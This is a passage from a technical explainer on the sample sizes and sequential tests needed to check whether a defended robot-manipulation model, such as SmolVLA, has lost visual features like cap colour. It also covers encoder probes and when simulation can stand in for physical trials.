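$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where n is the number of trials per model, and p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. At 5% significance, the test reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none. At 80% power, it detects a true difference of the chosen size 80% of the time. The two z values are then 1.96 and 0.84. For a fall from 80% to 70%, the result is 7.85 × 0.37/0.01, or about 290.

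| Fall in success rate | Trials per model |
|---|---|
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 65% | 135 |
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 50% | 36 |

So 80 trials per model can reliably detect only a fall of about 20 points or more. Many studies run far fewer trials. Among the papers in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* that state a number of real trials per condition, the most common number is 10. According to *RoboLab* (2026), a rate near 50% measured over 10 trials is uncertain by about 30 points either way. *RoboLab* recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task.

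Measuring choices instead of successes can reduce the number of trials needed. By the formula, detecting SmolVLA's fall in success would take about 37 trials per model, while detecting its fall in correct choices, from 97% to 51%, would take only 11 choices. The formula is unreliable for such small numbers, so 20 is safer. Hard cases need far more data. To confirm a difference as small as the one between red and pink (67% against 57%), the team would have needed about 400 choices per model, and it had fewer than 40.

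### Matching trials and ruling out a loss

Running both models from the same starting arrangement gives matched trials. The required number then depends on π_d, the share of arrangements in which one model succeeds and the other fails. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* gives the formula

$$n_{\text{pairs}}=\frac{\big[z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{\pi_d}+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\pi_d-\delta^2}\,\big]^2}{\delta^2}$$

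where δ is the difference between the two success rates. If the models disagree in 20% of arrangements, detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes 155 matched pairs instead of 290 trials per model.

Matched trials also show which successes the model lost. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) uses this method to compare each model's results with and without a change in the scene during a task. SmolVLA had the smallest fall in average success, 11.0 points, but it failed with the change in 56.1% of the cases it had completed without it. The average fell so little because the model completed only 26.1% of the unchanged tasks.

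A test that finds no significant fall doesn't prove there was none, because it may have had too few trials to detect one. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 claims that a compressed language model was equivalent to the original and found none that specified in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Equal average accuracy didn't prove equivalence either, since the two models got different questions right in 128 of the 145 comparisons where their accuracy was identical.

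The developer should therefore choose a margin m, the largest acceptable loss, before the trials begin. The defended model passes if the data rule out a larger loss. If there is truly no loss, the number of matched pairs needed is about

$$n=\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,\pi_d}{m^2}$$

with z values of 1.645 and 0.84. At 20% disagreement, a margin of 10 points takes 124 pairs and a margin of 5 points takes 495. Singh uses this formula to rule out differences in both directions, but the power is then only about 60%. It does give 80% when only a loss matters, as it does here.

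If a model must pass a separate test for each of the five features, no further correction for multiple testing is needed, because a model with an unacceptable loss in any one feature has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. But with 80% power per test, a sound model would pass all five only about a third of the time if the results were independent. Raising its chance of passing all five to 80% takes about 225 pairs per feature at the 10-point margin.

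### Stopping early

Running an ordinary significance test after every trial and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces STEP, a sequential test that allows for repeated checking. The developer sets the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, and STEP gives a rule for stopping or continuing after each pair of trials. When two models folded a towel with success rates of 56% and 92%, STEP needed 19 to 23 trials per model to tell them apart, depending on the maximum, instead of the planned 50.

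Small differences still take many trials to detect. For two models that placed a carrot on a plate, with success rates of 68% and 76%, STEP was inconclusive after 100 trials of each. The researchers calculated that a confident answer would have required a budget of about 500 trials if those were the true rates.

N-SCORE, which Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Beyond Binary Success*, also accepts partial scores. It keeps a running total X that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

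$$X_{n+1}=\big[1+\xi\,(r_{1,n}-r_{0,n})\big]\,X_n$$

To look for a loss, let r₁ be the undefended model's score and r₀ the defended model's, both between 0 and 1. The method sets the weight ξ, also between 0 and 1, before the next result is known. The test reports a loss when X reaches 1/α, which is 20 when the error rate α is 5%.

Suppose ξ stays at 0.5 and a trial scores 1 for the right bottle and 0 for the wrong one. Each time only the undefended model is right, X grows by half. Eight such results, with none in the other direction, raise X to 25.6 and end the test. With choices as different as SmolVLA's, reaching eight would take about 17 pairs on average.

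In a comparison on five real-robot tasks, partial scores reduced the total from 500 trials to 286, while STEP needed 376 when each trial was scored only as a success or failure. But partial credit can hide a lost feature. If grasping any bottle earns half the points, an arm that always grasps a bottle but chooses it at random still scores fairly well. The score should therefore depend first on whether the arm chooses the right bottle.

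A developer who wants to report exactly which features a model has lost is making several claims at once, so the tests need a correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% error rate among the tests, but this makes each one less sensitive. When a test reaches a decision, *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) transfers its unused share of the error rate to the remaining tests. This procedure needed up to 50% fewer real trials than other rigorous methods. It was designed to rank several robot models, so it would have to be adapted to test several features.

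These sequential methods assume independent trials, and an ordinary Wilson interval is not valid after early stopping. Reaching the maximum number of trials without a decision doesn't show that the model has kept the feature.

### Why an encoder probe is not enough

An easier check is a probe, a simple classifier trained to identify the cap colour from the visual encoder's features. It needs only labelled images, not robot trials. But if the encoder is frozen, as in SmolVLA, a probe can't detect a loss, because the defence doesn't change the encoder's features.

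A poor probe result is more informative than a good one. If the probe works with the undefended encoder but not with the defended one, the feature has probably become harder to extract or disappeared, and the robot is at risk. A good result shows only that the feature is available to the later parts of the model.

Probes are most useful after a behavioural test has found a loss. If the probe still identifies the colour, the developer can try retraining the action head. If it doesn't, the encoder probably needs retraining too.

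### When simulation can replace physical trials

Simulation suits early testing, because swapping two colours takes one line of code and running hundreds of trials takes little time or money. If the undefended model passes a simulated task and the defended one fails, the developer has enough reason to change the defence before testing on a real arm.

A pass in simulation is weaker evidence. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a controller that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and in 47 of 50 trials of the same task on a real arm. In the Toyota study, two tasks had higher success rates on real robots than in simulation. The simulator's time limit apparently explained one difference, and the researchers had not explained the other.

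Automatic scoring can introduce errors too. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) found defects in the programs that judge success in three simulated benchmarks. Correcting the defects did not change the models' rankings, but it changed some of the gaps between their scores, and a test for lost features depends on such gaps. For the sorting robot, the program must also record which bottle ended up in the bin.

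Simulation can reasonably replace most physical trials for features such as cap shape, if a small set of real trials gives similar results. It is poorly suited to testing colour under a lamp because the result depends on the real camera's exposure and white balance. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a few real trials with many simulated ones to estimate real performance. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, this method reduces the number of real trials needed by up to a quarter when real and simulated results agree closely, but not at all when they are unrelated.

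### What the plan cannot catch

The plan can only reveal the loss of features that someone has listed. If the warehouse later adds transparent bottles, the arm may need to detect reflections that the defence trained it to ignore. People who sort by hand can suggest more features, and the arm's mistakes during use may reveal others, but neither guarantees a complete list.

It can also miss losses that occur only when features combine. A model might choose colours correctly when both bin lamps are off, and use the lamps correctly when only one bottle is on the tray, yet fail when it must do both. Four features with two values each have 16 combinations. Varying the other features at random during each task covers them all. But a failure confined to one combination would lower an 80% success rate only to 75%, and detecting that drop takes about 1,090 trials per model.
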